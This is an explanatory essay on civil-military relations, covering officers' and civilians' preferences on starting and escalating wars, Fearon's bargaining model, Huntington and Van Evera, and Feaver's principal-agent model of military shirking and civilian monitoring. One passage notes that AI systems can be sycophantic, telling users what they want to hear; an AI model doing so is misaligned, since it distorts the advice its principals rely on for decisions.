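# Military and Civilian Preferences in Decisions to Use Force

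## Why does it matter if soldiers and leaders want different things?

In most countries, political leaders decide whether to use military force, while military officers advise them, plan the operations and carry them out. The two groups often disagree about when force is worth using and how much of it to use. Political scientists study these disagreements as part of civil-military relations, the study of how a country's armed forces, government and public deal with one another. They ask whether officers are more or less willing than civilians to go to war, and whether the difference changes what governments do. Artificial intelligence has added the question of whether leaders would go to war more or less often if machines that simply obeyed them did the work of military advisers and staffs.

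A much-quoted example of the disagreement dates from 1993, when the new Clinton administration was debating whether to intervene in the war in Bosnia. Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to use force. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's senior military adviser, repeatedly said in meetings that the country should not commit troops until it had a clear political objective. Albright asked him what the point was of having a "superb military" if the United States could not use it. Powell wrote in his memoir that he thought he would have an aneurysm, in a passage quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Remembering Powell's revealing exchange with Madeleine Albright* (2021). Albright confirmed the remark in an interview the week he died, NPR's *Albright and Powell, both secretaries of state* (2021), and attributed their disagreement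 to their backgrounds. She was born in Czechoslovakia and drew her lesson from Munich, the 1938 agreement that gave part of the country to Hitler, while Powell belonged to the Vietnam generation.

Albright and Powell retold the story together at a public event, transcribed in the Daniel K. Inouye Institute's *Finding Shared Values for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2015). In Albright's version, Powell would say the military could do what she wanted, then add that it would take 500,000 troops and a vast sum of money, and ask what she would tell the mother of a sergeant who had stepped on a land mine. Powell answered that the country had just used its military in Panama and the Persian Gulf and was using it in Somalia. He also said that the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state and defense and the national security adviser had all shared his view of Bosnia at the time. If he remembered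 correctly, the dispute was mostly among civilians, and he sided with the majority. His side's estimates still influenced the administration. In *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes (2016) report that an estimate of 400,000 troops for Bosnia left it "paralyzed".

### What a leader hands over

A president considering force needs the military to tell him what is possible, work out options, and carry out whatever he chooses. Davidson and colleagues call this a classic principal-agent problem. In economics, where the term originated, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have different aims or information. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with applying the idea to soldiers and governments. In Feaver's account,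 the two sides generally agree that the country should be secure but differ over the means. Officers also know more than civilians about military matters and about what they themselves are doing, so civilians need some way to monitor whether officers are doing what civilians want. In a democracy, the leader is also an agent, because the public delegates to the government, which then delegates to the military.

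Civilian leaders depend heavily on officers for information. *Principals with Agency* (2022), a study of American decisions on special operations forces, cyber operations and nuclear weapons, traces this dependence to combat experience and technical training that only people in uniform can get. Officers can omit or slant facts, and civilians have few ways to check. Officers can also narrow a leader's choices by declaring what is feasible. James Steinberg, a deputy national security adviser under Clinton, told Davidson and colleagues that in the late 1990s the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options" against al-Qaeda, and the administration largely handed counterterrorism to the CIA. Even after a leader decides, officers can carry out the order in a way that defeats its purpose, a form of what Feaver calls shirking.

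A high troop estimate can still be honest. Davidson and colleagues point out that planners count the supply and support units that civilians tend to forget, that a larger force usually lowers the risk to each soldier, and that the professional ethic teaches officers to overstate a threat rather than understate it. But a civilian who hears "400,000 troops" usually cannot tell whether the number reflects an honest margin of safety or an attempt to prevent the operation, and this would be a problem even if every officer were honest.

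This information advantage may not explain all of the military's influence. *Principals with Agency* examines cyber and nuclear cases in which presidents had credible experts outside the military and still ended up with the policy the military preferred. The study concludes that civilians choose to defer, largely because opposing the military would hurt them politically. Because it covers only cases in which the military's view prevailed, it cannot show how often that happens, but it does show that leaders can have better access to information and still defer to the military.

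The preference gap is the difference between what the leader wants and what the military wants in a given decision. It can change from one decision to the next because the same officer can want less force than the leader in one case and more in another. Powell resisted going into Bosnia, but he also held that a country that decides to use force should use it decisively.

### Starting a war and enlarging one

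Initiation is the decision to threaten or use force where none was being used, and escalation is the decision to use more force in a conflict already under way. A general may oppose a war but, once it has begun, ask for more troops than the president wants to send. Looking at only one of these decisions would give a misleading picture of the general's views on using force.

The Iran war of 2026 shows how easy it is to confuse a general's views on escalating a war with his views on starting it. Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, both raised doubts about escalation at a White House meeting in July. Two weeks later, Ynet's *Trump’s top general seeks Iran war ‘off-ramp’ as US military options narrow* (2026) reported that Caine had privately warned the president's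 senior advisers that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve his goals. If these accounts of private conversations are accurate, Caine was cautious about escalation, and so was a senior civilian. The accounts don't show what Caine thought about starting the war.

Anecdotes of this kind can support almost any view of officers, so researchers also count cases across many countries. They usually count militarized interstate disputes, which Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) define as connected episodes in which one state explicitly directs the threat, display or use of force at another state's government, forces, property or territory. They found more than 2,000 such disputes between 1816 and 1992, and the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* extends the data to 2014. These acts fall short of war, but a dispute can grow into one, so coders grade each dispute by the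 highest level of hostility that any state reached: a threat, a display of force such as a mobilization, a use of force such as a blockade or an attack, or war. They code the state that takes the first militarized action as the initiator.

These data have known faults. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, report thousands of errors in the older records and have published their own corrected set. They are rivals of the original team, but some of the errors are easy to see. For example, the hostilities between Germany and Belgium in 1939 and 1940 appear both as a separate dispute and as part of the Second World War. Gibler and Miller warn that some "initiators" are arbitrary, because when nobody can establish who started a clash, the coding rules place the state with the lower country number on the initiator's side. They also caution researchers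 studying escalation against assuming that each hostility level is worse than the one below it.

A more basic limit is that the list treats each state as a single unit. An entry shows that one country threatened or attacked another, but not whether its president or its generals wanted to. Anyone studying the preference gap needs other sources for that information.

### The puzzle of war between single actors

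Much of the theory of war treats each state as one actor with one set of beliefs and one set of costs, which leaves out disagreement between soldiers and leaders. Even under that assumption, war is hard to explain. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, starts from the observation that fighting destroys things, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war eventually produces. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find a bargain that both preferred, not just that a leader expected to gain from fighting.

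Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. War is therefore worth 60 minus 10, or 50, to A and 40 minus 10, or 30, to B. A should accept any division that gives it more than 50, and B should accept any that leaves it more than 30, so both prefer a division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war are *c*A and *c*B, measured as shares of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 20.

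The result holds under mild assumptions. The states must not enjoy gambling for its own sake (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception), and they must be able to divide the prize or compensate with side payments. Fearon doubts that truly indivisible prizes explain many wars, and the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) later argued that such cases are really commitment problems.

Fearon gives two main answers to the puzzle of why states fight when they could bargain. One is a commitment problem, where the states could reach a bargain today but one of them would have reason to break it later. If state A is growing stronger, it cannot credibly promise state B that it will not demand more in the future, so B may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The other answer is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that its opponent does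 not, and each has a reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. Since both sides know this, talking may not resolve the uncertainty.

### Whose costs, whose beliefs

To keep his theory simple, Fearon sets aside wars that happen because leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He says in a footnote that he thinks such mechanisms are very important in practice. Including them in the example shows what role officers play.

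A leader and an officer can agree completely about the odds in a war and still have different preferences, because they count its cost differently. If B offers A 45, a leader who counts the cost of war as 10 values war at 50 and turns the offer down. An officer whose troops would die in the war might count the cost as 25, value war at 35, and advise the leader to accept. The difference could also run the other way if the officer expects promotion or a bigger budget from the war and so counts its cost as less than the leader does.

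Suppose that A's leader bears none of the cost personally and listens to nobody who does. War is then worth 60 to him, and the range shrinks to between 60 and 70. Peaceful bargains still exist, and B would offer more if it understood the situation. If it doesn't, it may offer 55, which a leader who felt the full cost would have taken, and get a war. If the leader also expects fighting to bring him a private gain worth more than 10, such as an electoral advantage, no division will satisfy both sides.

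Beliefs about the odds of winning can also rule out a settlement. If A's advisers persuade the leader that his chance of winning is 85 percent, while B still puts it at 60, A will demand at least 75 and B will concede at most 70. Officers shape much of what a leader believes about those odds. An honest adviser lowers the risk of war when the leader is overconfident, and may raise it when the leader underestimates his chances.

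### Three things that obedience could mean

An obedient AI does what its principal intends and has no competing aims. It may or may not be candid, which means habitually telling the principal the truth as the adviser sees it, including what the principal does not want to hear. Human officers show that carrying out orders, having no aims of one's own and telling the truth are separate properties, though people who imagine a perfectly loyal staff tend to assume it has all three.

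Samuel Huntington, whose *The Soldier and the State* is a founding text of the field, held that officers must report what each course of action would involve and carry out the government's decision, even one that "runs violently counter" to their judgment (quoted in Blankshain). An officer can fulfill both duties and still care more than the president does about the lives of his soldiers. Another officer may follow every order exactly after slanting the advice that led to it. The historian Richard Kohn, also quoted in Blankshain, describes officers who frame the alternatives to suit themselves or predict "nasty consequences" from the ones they dislike.

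An aide can also be completely loyal to a leader yet useless as a source of accurate information. Fearon notes that the historian Geoffrey Blainey listed leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men as one cause of false optimism before wars. An AI system can have a similar fault, sycophancy, which is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can have this fault even if it follows every instruction and pursues no goal against its user.

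A system that does what a leader intends will not necessarily be candid, even though a leader who intends to win needs the truth. It would have to be candid with a leader who wants to know the odds, but not with one who has already decided and wants a memorandum to support the decision.

In the example, each property acts at a different point. An agent with no competing aims adds no losses of its own to the calculation. An agent without candour distorts the estimate of the odds. An agent that reliably carries out orders removes the chance that a decision for war will fail or be delayed in the ranks. Whether these properties would make war more or less likely depends on what human officers now contribute, and two questions about them need evidence.

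The effect of replacing officers with obedient machines depends partly on whether officers are more or less willing than civilians to use force. On the view known as military conservatism, officers are more reluctant than civilians to start wars, so replacing them would remove a restraint. On the militarism thesis, their training and their organisations' interests make them readier to use force, so replacing them would remove a source of pressure for war. The answer may differ between starting a conflict and escalating one, and between the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, and countries where the army is a political power in its own right.

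Another question is how far the gap between soldiers' and leaders' preferences changes decisions. Payne (2023) studied the "surge" of American troops in Iraq in 2007 and the later withdrawal. It found that Presidents Bush and Obama deferred to officers on the broad direction of the war, bargained with them over troop numbers, and sought advice elsewhere when officers disagreed. A leader who can do this already has some of what an obedient staff would give him. The more often leaders manage it, the less difference an obedient machine would make.

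## Why might officers be more cautious than civilians, or more warlike?

Supporters of military conservatism and of the militarism thesis both think that officers see a dangerous world and want larger forces to meet it. They disagree about whether officers with these views are usually more or less inclined than civilians to favor fighting when a leader asks for advice.

### The case for cautious officers

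In *O Soldado e o Estado*, the Portuguese edition of *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Huntington worked out what people would come to believe if their profession made them responsible for the state's military security, rather than surveying officers about what they wanted. The result is an ideal type, and he expected real officers to resemble it only as far as they were professionals.

The officer Huntington describes thinks human nature makes conflict permanent, so he puts little trust in treaties or international courts. He judges other states by what they can do, because intentions change and nobody can measure them. He would rather overstate a threat than miss one, and Huntington accepts that he will often see threats that do not exist. This outlook makes him want a bigger budget, regular troops instead of reserves, stockpiled weapons instead of factories that could build them, and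 the widest possible variety of forces.

Huntington's officer is also reluctant to fight, because war increases the dangers he is supposed to guard against. He accepts it only as a last resort and when victory is almost certain. Huntington thought such certainty rare, except when a powerful state fought a small or backward one. His officer calls for preparation but never feels prepared. *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012) quotes his conclusion that "the military man rarely favors war". Huntington also gives a less noble reason for this reluctance. A military chief runs one of the great institutions of his society, and even a victorious war disrupts it more than it disrupts any other institution. Some American naval officers complained that the Civil War had ruined the navy.

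The sociologist Morris Janowitz came to a similar view in 1960. Horowitz and Stam summarise him as arguing that civilians think professional soldiers are warlike because civilians know little about the military, and that officers are often more realistic about force. Horowitz and Stam list several reasons for officers' caution: soldiers are the ones who die, a setback can end a senior officer's career, and officers often think that civilians underestimate the losses a war will bring. Better estimates could settle a disagreement about likely losses, but they wouldn't change the fact that deaths and blame fall more heavily on officers than on most leaders.

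Huntington allowed one exception. An officer may favour a preventive war if he believes his country will eventually have to fight a certain rival and that his country's chances are getting worse. Huntington thought officers would seldom argue this way, because they know how hard it is to predict the future.

Huntington's method makes his theory difficult to refute. He wrote that a contrary statement from a soldier would not count against his account, which describes what the job requires and not what any particular officer thinks. A defender of the theory can therefore dismiss any belligerent general as unprofessional. It is also unclear how well the theory applies to armies that govern their countries, since Huntington thought taking part in politics made officers less professional. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?*, raises the possibility that cautious officers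 hold back because civilians can punish them for failed adventures, rather than because of the job itself.

### The case for warlike officers

The oldest form of the militarism thesis is that officers want war because they gain from it. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, traces this argument to Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in 1835 that officers want promotion and that wars bring it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter added in 1919 that armies built for past wars created new wars to justify themselves.

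The modern thesis owes more to three works published in 1984. Barry Posen wrote about military doctrine between the world wars, Jack Snyder about the war plans of 1914, and Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, about the faith in attack that spread through Europe before that war.

Training is one reason officers might be more warlike. Horowitz and Stam cite Posen and Snyder for the idea that people trained to use force come to see it as an effective answer to political problems and give less thought to other answers. An officer can have this bias without enjoying war, just as a diplomat may put too much faith in talks.

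Officers also have interests as members of an organisation. Van Evera points out that most of them have only one possible employer for their skills and face retirement in middle age unless they are promoted. A growing army has more senior posts, so growth can save an officer's career. He cites a 1971 study by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who found that the American military had asked for 25 to 35 percent more than the president and Congress thought adequate in every year since the Second World War. In an extreme case, the Japanese admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa said in 1934 that even war with the United States was acceptable "if it will get us a budget". Officers want autonomy as well, because civilians who understand an army's affairs are better able to cut it or force it to change.

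These interests can divide a military. Between the world wars, the Japanese army favoured confronting the Soviet Union, while the navy favoured moving south, which risked war with the United States. Each service backed the foreign policy that best justified its budget, so a leader may get conflicting advice from the military.

The three studies from 1984 deal mostly with offensive doctrine. An attacker chooses the time and place, which lets a staff fight the war it has planned. Before 1914, European armies took this preference for attack to extremes, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defending easier. Van Evera quotes the French general Ferdinand Foch, who thought he could prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers have an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute. If everyone can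 fire ten times a minute, the advantage grows to 10,000. This calculation leaves out the defenders' advantage of shooting from trenches at men crossing open ground.

People who believe that attacking is easy have more reason to act early. One reason is preemption, or moving first because whoever does so gains an advantage. According to Van Evera, the size of that advantage depends on whether a state can mobilise or attack in secret, how much doing so would change the balance of forces, and how much territory that change would win or save. If any of these is absent, moving first gains nothing. When attacking is easy, even a small lead in forces can win a lot of territory.

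The other reason is prevention, in which a state that expects to grow weaker fights before its window of opportunity closes. This motive arises from the commitment problem described earlier. In the bargaining example above, state A has a 60 percent chance of winning and values war at 50. Suppose A's officers persuade the leader that this chance will soon fall to 40 percent. The bargaining range will then run from 30 to 50, so no later settlement would give A more than the 50 it expects from fighting now. Unless B can offer enough before then to make up for A's later loss, A's leader has a reason to attack now.

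If A's chance will really fall only to 55 percent, the later range runs from 45 to 65 and the case for war is much weaker. An officer who habitually overstates threats, like the one Huntington describes, could therefore persuade a leader to fight a war that the officer does not want.

### Offensive plans and the wish for war

An officer's preference for offensive doctrine is about how to fight if war comes. As Horowitz and Stam point out in a note on Snyder's work, it does not necessarily mean a bias towards using force in the first place. A general can plan to invade a neighbour on the first day of a war and hope never to use the plan. To show that he is warlike, a historian would need evidence that he preferred invasion to peace, and not just to fighting defensively.

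Offensive plans can still help to cause wars. According to the bookseller Akademika's description of his book, Snyder argued that planners' biases make war more likely by encouraging offensive postures "even when the motive is self-defense". A neighbour who sees troops massing at the border cannot easily tell why they are there, and may mobilise too.

By 2001 Van Evera had rejected the old claim that armies want war. In his view, they try to persuade civilians "to buy force, not to use it". To do this, officers exaggerate how hostile other states are, how easy conquest would be and how quickly windows of opportunity are closing. Civilians who believe them may decide to fight. Sometimes officers come to believe these claims themselves, which he calls blowback.

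Van Evera also made a rough count of cases, while admitting that nobody had done a complete survey. He found militaries somewhat more hawkish than civilians. The difference disappeared when he excluded cases such as Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, where he thought the officers had probably absorbed their own propaganda. Excluding those cases makes sense when asking whether officers are warlike by nature, but they belong in the count when judging the advice officers give, because a leader who depends on it gets the same advice whether it comes from nature or from propaganda.

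Huntington and Van Evera could therefore both be right about the same officer, who may advise against a particular war after spending years convincing the cabinet that war is coming.

### The Weinberger and Powell criteria

The best-known American rules for limiting the use of force came from a civilian. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, set them out in November 1984, a year after a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weinberger’s Six Tests* (2004) describes their peacekeeping mission as ill-defined. The tests of Weinberger (1984), in *The Uses of Military Power*, apply to sending combat troops abroad:

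- The engagement must be vital to the interests of the United States or its allies.
- The country should commit troops wholeheartedly and with the intention of winning, or not at all.
- It should have clear political and military objectives and send the forces needed to achieve them.
- It should keep reassessing whether its forces fit its objectives.
- It should have reasonable assurance that the public and Congress will support the commitment.
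- Combat should be a last resort.

In *U.S. Forces*, Powell (1992) preferred asking questions to following fixed rules when deciding whether to use force. He asked whether the political objective was important, clear and understood, whether nonviolent means had failed, whether force would achieve the objective and at what cost, and how the situation might develop once force had changed it. He thought a fixed list of rules was dangerous because an enemy would know what to expect and because no list could fit every crisis.

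Weinberger and Powell objected to sending less force than the goal required and adding more later. Powell warned that when a little "surgical" bombing fails, new experts arrive to recommend "just a little escalation". But neither man asked for overwhelming force every time. Weinberger said the country should not hesitate to send a small force where one would do, and thought one might have stopped Hitler in the Rhineland. Powell accepted aims short of victory, such as those of the 1986 air strikes on Libya.

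Criteria like these make it harder to enter a war or to fight one by half measures. Some generals were wary of both long before Weinberger's speech. In *Korea, the Never-Again Club, and Indochina*, Petraeus (1987) describes how most of the generals who directed the Korean War resented the limits on it and called for military victory. One of them, Mark Clark, regretted that the United States had not beaten the communists thoroughly, and in 1954 he warned that the country should never again be "mousetrapped" into another defensive war in Korea.

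The issue came up that spring, when Vietnamese communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Indochina. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured American air strikes to save it. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, answered that ground troops would have to follow, and his staff estimated that winning would take the equivalent of seven to twelve divisions. A vice admiral in the Pentagon had already made the same objection: "One cannot go over Niagara Falls in a barrel slightly." Petraeus concludes that most of the military leaders objected to limited intervention rather than to intervention itself.

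### How one officer can oppose a war and then ask for more force

An officer can hold both positions without changing his mind about anything. Suppose a government is considering an operation abroad, and success is worth 10 to the civilians and 6 to the officers. A limited operation has a 50 percent chance of success, and the civilians rate its drawbacks at 2 and the officers at 4. A large operation has a 90 percent chance, and the civilians rate its drawbacks at 7 and the officers at 6. Each side multiplies the chance of success by the value it places on success, then subtracts its rating of the drawbacks.

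| Option | Civilians | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Limited operation | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 | 0.5 × 6 − 4 = −1 |
| Large operation | 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 2 | 0.9 × 6 − 6 = −0.6 |
| Go in, then withdraw | −3 | −5 |

Before the war, the officers want to stay out and the civilians want the limited operation. The civilians decide, and the troops go in. The closest option to staying out is now withdrawal, which the civilians value at −3 because of the embarrassment and the officers at −5 because of the wasted lives and blame for a defeat. The officers' best remaining option is the large operation, at −0.6, while the civilians still prefer the limited one. The officers who argued against the war now ask for more troops than the civilians want to send, although the officers' values and estimates haven't changed. They always preferred the large operation to the limited one, but that preference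 didn't matter while staying out was still possible.

The officers initially oppose going in because they value the goal less than the civilians do. If it were worth 10 to them too, the limited operation would be worth 1 and the large one 3, and they would favour going in. If the goal were worth 7 to them, the large operation would be worth 0.3 and the limited one −0.5, so they would support a big war but prefer staying out to fighting a small one. Petraeus found this position among most of the chiefs in 1954, and it is close to Weinberger's second test.

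The officers' later wish to escalate depends on the burden that the extra force puts on each side. Moving from the limited to the large operation raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, which is worth 4 to the civilians and 2.4 to the officers. It also adds 5 to the civilians' burden but only 2 to the officers'. That difference is an assumption, but a reasonable one in many cases, because a larger force may protect each soldier better and make defeat less likely, while the civilians have to find the money and keep the public's support. If the large operation's total burden on the officers were more than 6.4, they would rather keep the war limited. If its total burden on the civilians were less than 6, they would want to escalate as well.

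The cost of leaving matters too. Officers who could withdraw at a cost of less than 0.6 would ask to go home.

The example also assumes that both sides agree about the odds and that the odds stay the same. Van Evera thinks officers tend to be pessimistic about future wars in peacetime and too optimistic once a war has begun, which leads them to prolong wars that are lost or stalemated. Like the officer in the example, such an officer opposes the war and then asks for more troops, but he asks because he has come to believe the war is going well enough to win, while the officer in the example may still think it was a mistake. Historians could tell the two apart by comparing officers' private estimates before and during the war.

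### What each theory predicts

The militarism thesis needs two columns here, because Van Evera's later version does not assume that officers want war.

| Decision | Military conservatism | Militarism thesis: officers favour force | Van Evera: officers sell force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Officers are more reluctant than civilians, except when victory is almost certain | Officers are readier than civilians | Officers and civilians differ little unless officers believe their own propaganda, but wars are more common where the military shapes civilian opinion |
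| Escalation | Officers who have lost the argument want enough force to win, or want to leave | Officers want more force because they trust it and their organisation gains from it | Officers become too optimistic and want to continue |
| Timing | Officers want to wait until they are better prepared | Officers want to strike before the enemy does or before a window closes | Officers exaggerate closing windows, and civilians act on the warnings |

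A general's request for more troops in the middle of a war is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because it is consistent with all of them. Advice given before a war is better evidence, especially when a rival is growing stronger. Huntington's officer would usually say that the future is too uncertain to justify attacking now, while an officer of the militarist type would want to attack while he could. Germany has had officers of both types. Van Evera reports that Prussian and German officers pressed Bismarck almost continually for preventive wars. In the late 1930s, according to Huntington, the commanding generals of the German army believed almost unanimously that Hitler's foreign policy would ruin the country.

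## How can a military resist a decision it dislikes?

Officers in established democracies rarely refuse an order outright. They have quieter ways to get the outcome they want, and many of these work best before the leader has decided. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) gives the best-known account of when officers use them, treating civilian control as a game between a civilian principal and a military agent. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether Feaver's account suits Africa's newer democracies, describes it in detail.

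### Working, shirking and the right to be wrong

In Feaver's terms, an agent works when it does what the principal wants in the way the principal wants, and shirks when it does not, however hard it tries. *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (Wood 2026) gives an example of shirking from the Cold War. The US Air Force had orders to plan a bombing campaign that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe, but it planned to bomb targets inside the Soviet Union instead because it preferred strategic bombing.

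Feaver lists six things that civilians want from the military. Three concern the job itself. Civilians want officers to do what they are asked, with full effort and competently. The other three concern authority. Civilians want to make the key decisions in substance as well as in name, to choose which decisions they leave to officers, and to have a military that does not weaken civilian supremacy in the long run, even while it follows orders.

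Feaver counts some helpful acts as shirking. Suppose a general is sure that a planned raid will fail, so he tells the president it needs twice as many troops as he believes it does, and the president cancels it. If the general was right, the country is better off. But the general has made the president's decision for him, and the president does not know it. The general may be wrong next time, and the president will have no better way to tell.

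Feaver writes that civilians in a democracy "have the right to be wrong". Citizens decide through the people they elect, even on matters that experts understand better. He thinks a republic is better served "even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking", so he wants officers to argue strenuously against a foolish adventure and then carry it out faithfully.

The right to be wrong does not cover illegal orders, which officers have a duty to refuse. Defense One's *What game theory says about a MAGA military* (2024) presents the usual view as a simple game in which an order is either lawful or unlawful, the military either follows or refuses it, and the correct move is always obvious. The article is about an order that fits this game badly because it undermines democratic norms but is not clearly illegal. Under Feaver's rule, the officer should obey it, even though Feaver defends the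 rule partly because it protects democracy.

### The game, move by move

In Feaver's model, civilians first choose how closely to monitor the military. Officers then work or shirk, depending on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them. If civilians detect shirking, they decide whether to punish it. Feaver doesn't treat punishment as automatic, as most principal-agent models do, because a president may find it too politically damaging to punish a popular general.

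Suppose the officers gain 4 by shirking instead of working. They lose 12 if punished, and they are punished half the times they are caught. If close monitoring catches shirking with a probability of 0.8, their expected loss from punishment is 0.8 × 0.5 × 12 = 4.8, which is more than 4, so they work. If light monitoring catches it with a probability of only 0.3, the expected loss is 1.8, so they shirk.

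The civilians have to anticipate how the officers will respond when they choose how closely to monitor them. Suppose the civilians lose 6 if the officers shirk but recover 5 of it if they detect the shirking, and that they lose 2 more from close monitoring than from light monitoring, in staff time and the officers' resentment. Under light monitoring, the officers would shirk, and with a 0.3 chance of detection the civilians would expect to lose 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5. Under close monitoring, the officers would work and the civilians would lose only 2, so the civilians monitor closely.

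Changing one number at a time produces the other possible outcomes.

| Change to the example | What the officers do | What the civilians choose | Civilians' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Work only under close monitoring | Close monitoring | 2 |
| Shirking gains the officers 1.5 | Work under either | Light monitoring | 0 |
| Punishment follows detection 40 percent of the time | Shirk under either | Close monitoring | 4 |
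| Close monitoring costs 5 more than light | Work only under close monitoring | Light monitoring, and they put up with shirking | 4.5 |

To state the conditions generally, let *g* be the officers' gain from shirking, *P* their loss if punished, and *q* the chance that detected shirking is punished. Let *d* and *D* be the chances of detection under light and close monitoring. Let *L* be the civilians' loss from shirking, *R* the part they recover when they detect it, and *k* the extra burden of close monitoring on them.

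- If *dqP* is greater than *g*, the civilians monitor lightly and the officers work.
- If *g* lies between *dqP* and *DqP*, the civilians monitor closely and the officers work, provided that *k* is less than *L* − *dR*. Otherwise the civilians monitor lightly and the officers shirk.
- If *g* is greater than *DqP*, the officers shirk whatever happens. The civilians still monitor closely if *k* is less than (*D* − *d*)*R*.

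An agent with nothing to gain by shirking would work even if nobody watched it.

When civilians watch closely and officers shirk anyway, the result looks like a crisis because both sides are unhappy with reason. Feaver thought this described the United States in the 1990s. During the Cold War, in his view, civilians had also watched closely, but officers had mostly worked. He argued that officers began to shirk because the gap between civilian and military preferences had widened and they had less reason to fear punishment from President Clinton. The explanation fits, but nobody can observe *g* or *q* directly. Inferring a low fear of punishment from the shirking itself would be circular, so testing the theory requires separate evidence of what officers expected.

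### Watching and punishing soldiers

Feaver describes several ways civilians can monitor the military. The least intrusive include choosing officers who are likely to work and relying on what he calls fire alarms, outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services who complain when something is wrong. Police patrols are more intrusive, because civilians look for trouble themselves through audits, required reports and investigative hearings. Civilians can also take back a delegated task, such as part of the planning of an operation. Since officers value their autonomy, civilians can offer to watch them less closely as a reward for working.

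Choosing the right officers is difficult because every candidate for high command has a reason to look diligent and loyal. Feaver also thinks it at least plausible that the personality traits that help officers win battles make them troublesome subordinates.

Wood explains why even close monitoring misses a lot, drawing on the economist Gordon Tullock's theory of bureaucracy. It is easy to check whether a mechanic has changed a tyre, but hard to see how much thought went into a war plan. Wars are too rare to test most plans, and most civilians lack the military experience to judge them. Monitoring is harder still in a large organisation. If an organisation has ten levels and each obeys 90 percent of what it hears from above, only about 35 percent of the leader's wishes reach the bottom (0.9 to the tenth power). A president who sees a poor result cannot easily tell whether the chiefs shirked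 or whether their orders were only partly carried out lower down.

Leaders can judge military advice better when they can compare it with other advice. In the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt found out how thin his own chiefs' staff work was only when he saw the studies behind their British counterparts' proposals. In Vietnam, the Joint Chiefs recommended another 90,000 servicemen when President Johnson wanted to keep the commitment small. The head of the Marine Corps disagreed with the other chiefs and offered a plan for 5,000 Marines, which Johnson accepted. Wood uses the episode to show that each chief pursues his own service's interests, but it also shows how a leader can gain from rivalry among his advisers. Such rivalry doesn't guarantee good advice, since the smaller plan was also the one Johnson wanted to hear.

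Civilians who catch an officer shirking can impose punishments ranging from a private rebuke to budget cuts, forced retirement at a lower rank and court-martial, but they do not always do so. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two generals they consider undoubtedly insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell scuttled President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the military, but served out his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

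Wood attributes the political risk of opposing the military to its good standing with voters. That risk helps to explain Clinton's restraint, but it does not explain why Truman dismissed MacArthur, a national hero, when Truman himself was deeply unpopular. Whether a president punishes a general also depends on what he thinks he will lose by letting the offence pass.

### The means of resistance

An officer who wants to prevent an operation can start by raising his estimates of the troops, time or deaths involved, until the leader loses interest. *Agency Theory* compares him to a car mechanic, who knows more than the owner about what is wrong with the car and profits from recommending the most expensive repair.

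An officer can also choose which options a leader sees. A leader who receives three plans, one far too small, one impossibly large and one in between, is formally free to choose, but the officer who wrote the list has largely made the decision. The scholars Brooks, Golby and Urben made a similar complaint, that officers send proposals straight to the secretary of defense, past the civilian staff who are supposed to review them. *The Process Is Working* (2021) replies that civilians already have the remedy, because the secretary can refuse to read any proposal his own staff has not seen. That is a fair reply, but the remedy helps much less with an estimate that the staff has seen and cannot check.

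Once a leader has made a decision, officers can resist it by carrying it out slowly. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* counts foot-dragging as shirking, along with leaks to the press meant to undercut a policy or a person. Deliberate delay is hard to prove, because an official who wants to block a delivery looks much like one who wants the paperwork to be right. During the Rwandan genocide in 1994, for example, the Pentagon spent weeks settling the terms on which it would supply armoured vehicles to United Nations troops.

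Officers can also resist a decision by appealing to Congress or the public. In 1949, after the secretary of defense cancelled a large aircraft carrier, senior naval officers argued against the administration's plans before Congress. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the navy's chief, lost his post soon afterwards. In 2006, several retired generals publicly called for Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, to resign, an episode known as the Revolt of the Generals. Retired officers are no longer in the chain of command, but their criticism carries weight partly because people assume that serving officers agree with it.

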